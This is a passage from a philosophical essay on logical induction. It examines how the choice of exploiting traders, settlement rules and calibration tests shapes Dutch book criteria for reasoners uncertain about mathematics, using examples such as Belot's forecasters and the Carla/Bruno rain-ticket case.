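The market has two kinds of "or" and two kinds of "and". Suppose G costs $0.60, so "not G" is worth $0.40.

| Contract | What it pays | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "G or not G", first kind | Whichever of the two has the higher price | $0.60 |
| "G or not G", second kind | The sum of the two, up to $1 | $1.00 |
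| "G and not G", first kind | Whichever of the two has the lower price | $0.40 |
| "G and not G", second kind | The amount by which their sum exceeds $1 | $0.00 |

With the first kind, "G or not G" isn't certain and a contradiction can be worth money. The second kind avoids both results, but it makes "G and G" worth only $0.20, a third of the value of G.

*market logic ii* says that Dutch book arguments often use financial set-ups "rigged" in favour of their conclusions, and acknowledges that its own market has built-in assumptions too, such as the price limits of $0 and $1. Its result also differs from Eisenstat's, because betting against a bet against G gives back G. In this market, "not not G" therefore always implies G, which does not hold in general in intuitionistic logic. The two attempts to remove classical logic have produced different logics, so someone still has to choose between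 them.

### Statements that may never be settled

The exploiters could be chosen descriptively, by looking at how bets actually pay out, but for many mathematical statements there is no date by which anyone will know whether they are true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* proposes using a game to settle bets on such statements.

The statement "some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but a ticket that paid according to the numbers checked so far would appear to win every day. On day 100, for example, 100 is at least as large as every number checked. In the game, the ticket's owner instead names a finite list of candidates, say 10 and 1,000, and an opponent replies with a finite list of challengers, say 1,001. Neither candidate is that large, so the owner gets nothing. A program can always beat the owner by adding 1 to the largest candidate, so the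 price approaches $0. Similarly, the price of a statement approaches $1 if some program can always win as the owner.

This leaves out some statements that classical mathematicians consider true, such as "every program either stops by some step or never stops". Here the opponent names a program, and the owner must name a step by which it will stop if it ever does. No program can name a correct step in every case, so none can always win as the owner. No program can always win as the opponent either, because whichever program it names, some owner will happen to have the right step written down. The theorem therefore doesn't determine where the price ends up.

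The traders in this market are efficient programs with limited budgets, much as in logical induction. But they exploit the market only if they accumulate unlimited cash, whereas in logical induction shares can have value even if they never pay out. A constructivist, who accepts that something exists only when there is a method for finding it, may prefer to count only cash, while a classical mathematician may prefer to count shares too. They would be disagreeing about mathematical truth, and could still agree about how a good reasoner behaves.

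*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* also aims to explain people's trust in a formal theory by how much money traders make using it. That explanation wouldn't need a claim about how people ought to reason, but it would depend on the rules of the game.

### A weaker criterion

Suppose a reasoner could skip to a logical inductor's final prices and post them every day from the start. These prices are coherent, but they fail the criterion because a variant of the trader who bought shares in ever longer runs of heads can exploit them. This trader uses the prices to find the outcome the reasoner considers less likely for each toss, given the tosses before it, and bets on that sequence instead. Each extra toss at least halves the price, so the trader's spending is limited as before, while its possible gains are unlimited. (Making its orders continuous takes some extra care.) A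 real logical inductor avoids this exploitation because its prices are still changing, and it can raise the price of the trader's sentence before the trader has bought too much.

It seems odd that a reasoner should fail because it has finished thinking. An unpublished variant of the criterion, sometimes called weak logical induction, allows unchanging prices. For any one list of theorems, it accepts reasoners that the original rejects. But if a method must pass for every list of theorems it could receive, the two criteria accept exactly the same methods, according to a result mostly due to Eisenstat. The exact conditions of the result are uncertain.

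There is good reason to require this, because a method that passes for only one list may have no skill at learning. Its author could have written in the theorems beforehand. Preferring learning to foreknowledge might be a norm, or it might just identify the theory's subject, which is induction.

### Does the criterion explain the list?

Garrabrant and colleagues begin with 17 things that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from a good reasoner who is uncertain about mathematics. Some are familiar, such as being calibrated and expecting one's later opinions to be better. One of the stranger ones is to answer sensibly when asked what would follow from an impossibility. If you had asked a mathematician before 1994 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, they would have said that certain unusual elliptic curves exist, not that 1 = 2, although logically a false mathematical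 statement implies both. Another is to let old evidence support a new theory, as the long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's theory of gravity.

"Logical Induction" presents an algorithm designed to satisfy only two items on its list of desirable properties for a reasoning method, that a program can carry out the method and that nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice. Ten other properties on the list follow from these two, which the paper offers as evidence for its criterion.

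The criterion can be a reason to want the other ten, and they can also be a reason to accept the criterion. Similarly, physicists accept a theory of gravity because it predicts the planets' orbits, and they also use it to explain those orbits. The criterion explains why the ten belong together, since a reasoner who lacks any one of them gives some efficient trader a way to make unlimited gains. But astronomers can observe an orbit without any opinion about how planets ought to move, whereas the evidence for the criterion consists largely of opinions about how a good reasoner would think. People who share those opinions learn something from the theorems, but people who see no point in calibration won't be persuaded unless they also mind losing to the traders.

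The list also shows that these opinions don't settle every question. One item, which goes back to Haim Gaifman, is that someone who has seen every instance of a general claim should become certain of the claim. A logical inductor fails this for the claim that arithmetic is consistent. If the claim is true, the theorems eventually confirm every instance of it, but the inductor never becomes certain. No computable method that is coherent in the limit can have Gaifman's property. Garrabrant and colleagues keep computability because they want a method that a limited reasoner could follow, at least in principle. They also doubt whether always knowing what one knows, an item their method does satisfy, is clearly desirable.

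If the ten properties also implied the criterion, the criterion would just restate the list in terms of money. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* aims for something like this, a theorem that every method with the desirable properties is equivalent to a market of all the polynomial-time traders, but it proves the equivalence only for methods that meet the criterion. If a reasoner could have all ten properties and still be exploitable, then the criterion requires something more, and we would have to ask why that extra requirement matters.

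### Every possible trader

There are at least six general policies for choosing exploiters. Excluding nobody seems to need the least judgement, but then no computable reasoner passes, because some trader could always calculate the reasoner's prices in advance and profit from χ.

Forecasters face a similar limit. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, considers a weak test that divides days into those when a forecaster gives snow at least a 50% chance and those when the forecaster gives it less. To pass, the average forecast in each group must match the frequency of snow in the long run. Every forecaster who doesn't randomize fails this test for some sequence of days with and without snow. Each set of tests defines its own notion of calibration, and almost any interesting set includes this test.

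Belot shows that such weather is in one sense typical. Imagine two players who take turns extending a record of snowy and snowless days, each adding as many days as they like. To make the forecaster fail, the second player follows Dawid's rule on each turn, making it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50%, until the average forecast in one of the two groups is at least 25 percentage points off. The second player can do this on every turn, whatever the first player has done, so the forecasts never settle into agreement with the weather. Mathematicians call a set of sequences *meagre*, or negligible, if the second player in such a game can always keep the record out of it. For every forecaster, the set of weather sequences on which they pass is therefore meagre.

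However, a forecaster who starts with a probability for every possible sequence of weather and updates by conditionalization will be certain of passing. Belot asks whether it can be rational to be so certain of success when success is so rare. The answer depends on which of two mathematical senses of "rare" matters: the one given by the forecaster's own probabilities, in which failure is rare, or the one in which success is rare.

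Randomizing helps against some tests but not all of them. *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) considers forecasters who randomize without taking account of which forecasts they happened to give earlier. None of them can stay calibrated against every efficient rule that uses both the weather and the forecasts.

A defender can reply that an ideal nobody reaches may still be useful, because some reasoners may come closer to it than others, just as some wheels are closer to a perfect circle. But to judge which reasoner comes closer to withstanding every trader, we have to decide how to weigh a large loss to one trader against small losses to many, or an early loss against a late one. Those weights make some traders count more than others, and this policy was meant to avoid choosing between them.

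### Traders no stronger than the agent

It seems fairer to match the traders' resources to the agent's, much as Hitchcock proposed that a bookmaker should know no more than the agent. An exact match is impossible because a logical inductor has to be more powerful than the traders it resists, but the traders could be only slightly weaker.

If the class of exploiters shrinks with the agent's computing power, however, an agent can pass the test by becoming weaker. Suppose Mr B can carry out 1,000 steps of calculation a day, and a trader who needs 500 steps has found a pattern in his mistakes. Mr B then sells his computer and has only ten steps a day. The trader is now too strong to be in the class, so Mr B passes with the same bad prices.

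Oesterheld and colleagues face a similar problem in choosing hypotheses. Their criterion works for any set of hypotheses, and their examples include all three-layer neural networks and all computer programs of eight megabytes. They say the set should generally contain every hypothesis about how to act that the agent is willing to consider. The criterion then requires very little of an agent that is willing to consider only taking the bus, even if the tram is always faster.

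This policy relies on the principle that a loss counts against an agent only if the agent could have seen it coming, which is a principle about blame. A defender can leave out the principle and define the class in purely descriptive terms, for example as all traders who take at most 500 steps a day. But if someone asks why Mr B should still face those traders after selling his computer, the obvious answer is that he ought not to have made himself so ignorant.

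### The opponents it will actually meet

Another option is to count only the opponents the agent will actually meet, which is an empirical matter. Yudkowsky's idea of coherence as seen by humans is close to this. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that if an AI system improves enough, through people's work or its own, humans won't be able to predict any large violation of coherence in its behaviour. A mistake simple enough for humans to foresee should also be easy to remove.

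A variant of a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais illustrates a foreseeable mistake. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Suppose Mr B has these preferences and a switch is set to give him the 10% chance of $1 million. He pays a cent to change it to the 9% chance of $5 million. Someone then rolls a ten-sided die. Nine times out of ten, Mr B gets nothing under either setting. Otherwise, the choice is now between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so he pays a second cent to return the switch to its original setting.

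Other violations would remain. Suppose someone asks the system how likely a theorem is to be true, and later how likely it is that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true. The lemma may suggest a proof, so the second answer may be higher than the first, although two statements can't be more likely together than either one is alone. A human who compared the answers would notice the inconsistency, but couldn't have predicted it without thinking of the lemma first.

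Arbital also concedes some loopholes. A predictable inconsistency might do the system no harm, in which case nobody would bother to remove it. Developers might make a system powerful by running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of computing power, with no process that corrects the algorithms. And there might be something undiscovered that is better than probability theory and expected utility.

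This requires no norm of reasoning. As Arbital points out, the process that removes these mistakes only has to respond to the wasted cents as a problem, whether or not they count as irrational. But whether an agent counts as rational now depends on who is around to exploit it. On a desert island, Mr B counts as rational whatever his prices are. If people develop better tools for predicting AI systems, a system that seemed coherent can stop seeming so without having changed. A defender will reply that a lock is also good enough only relative to the local burglars. That is a fair reply if we want to predict behaviour or prevent losses. It is less convincing as a defence of an account of rationality, since few people think that Mr B becomes a better reasoner by moving somewhere with fewer swindlers.

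### The class that yields the wanted theorems

We could also decide which theorems we want and then choose a class of exploiters large enough to guarantee them. Polynomial time was chosen partly this way.

If we want the theorems because they describe how a good reasoner behaves, we have assumed a norm before choosing any traders. A defender of the criterion can reply that wanting something isn't a norm. An insurance company may want calibrated prices without claiming that everyone ought to want them. This reply works, but it means we can't use the criterion to persuade anyone that calibration is worth having, because someone who didn't want calibration would have chosen a different class of traders.

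### What every reasonable class agrees on

Perhaps we don't need to choose a class of traders if all reasonable classes lead to the same verdict on a reasoner, as they sometimes would. It is hard to imagine a useful class without the simple traders who exploit a reasoner that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.90 forever, or one whose price for some sentence keeps swinging between $0.40 and $0.60. The result about the weak criterion also shows that two standards that look different can agree.

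The difficulty is deciding which classes are "reasonable". We can't consult every class, because the empty class exploits nobody, so no reasoner would fail against all of them. A defender could replace the word with a description, such as "every class that contains all the linear-time traders and no trader slower than polynomial time". But a reasoner fails against all of these classes exactly when it fails against the linear-time traders, and passes against all of them exactly when it withstands every polynomial-time trader. So we have chosen two classes instead of one, and we have no verdict on reasoners that withstand every linear-time trader but not every polynomial-time trader.

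Agreement shrinks further if the settlement rule can also vary. If Eisenstat's version counts as reasonable, the reasonable versions do not all require even that the prices of S and "not S" add up to $1.

### No privileged class

Finally, we could stop looking for the right class of exploiters and always state which class we mean. Physicists treat simultaneity, which was de Finetti's model of a good definition, in a similar way. Whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on the frame of reference, and physicists specify the frame without asking which one is rational to use.

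This policy requires no norm. It still allows some comparisons, since anyone who withstands a class of traders also withstands every class inside it. But for many pairs of classes, neither contains the other, so the policy can't rank withstanding one above withstanding the other.

Suppose the chance of rain in a town depends on the date and the air pressure. The pressure is low on half of the odd-numbered days and half of the even-numbered days, with no pattern.

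| | Barometer low | Barometer high |
|---|---|---|
| Odd-numbered day | 90% | 50% |
| Even-numbered day | 50% | 10% |

Carla has a calendar but no barometer. It rains on 70% of odd-numbered days, so on those days she prices a $1 rain ticket at $0.70. On even-numbered days, she prices it at $0.30. Bruno has a barometer but never knows the date. He prices the same ticket at $0.70 when the barometer is low and $0.30 when it is high.

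Traders who have a barometer and no calendar can exploit Carla. When the barometer is low, it rains 70% of the time, but her price averages only $0.50, because half of those days are even-numbered. A trader who buys from her on every such day gains an average of 20 cents a ticket. By staking a small part of a fixed budget each time, the trader can almost certainly make unlimited gains without risking more than the budget. The same traders can't do this to Bruno, whose price already matches how often it rains at each barometer reading. Traders who have a calendar and no barometer can exploit Bruno in the same way, but not Carla.

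| Traders | Against Carla | Against Bruno |
|---|---|---|
| Neither instrument | Can't exploit her | Can't exploit him |
| Calendar only | Can't exploit her | Exploit him |
| Barometer only | Exploit her | Can't exploit him |
| Both instruments | Exploit her | Exploit him |

Each entry in this table has a definite answer that two people with opposite ideas about good reasoning would agree on. But the table doesn't establish whether Carla or Bruno is more rational. Carla and Bruno get the same result against traders with neither instrument, and also against traders with both, while the two classes with only one instrument give conflicting results. De Finetti's squared penalty doesn't separate Carla and Bruno either, since both average 0.21.

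The table would be the same even if Carla and Bruno had the same evidence and computing power. Suppose that, instead of reading instruments, they can calculate either fact from the same public data, but each calculation takes a whole day and each of them has one computer. Carla always does one calculation and Bruno always does the other. Limiting the traders to one computer each doesn't help, because they can still do either calculation, so this class of traders exploits both forecasters.

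To call Carla more rational, we would have to say that resisting traders who calculate the date matters more than resisting traders who calculate the pressure. There may be practical reasons to prefer one kind of resistance. A ferry company that sells rain tickets to passengers with barometers will lose less money if Bruno sets the prices, but that reason depends on who its passengers are.
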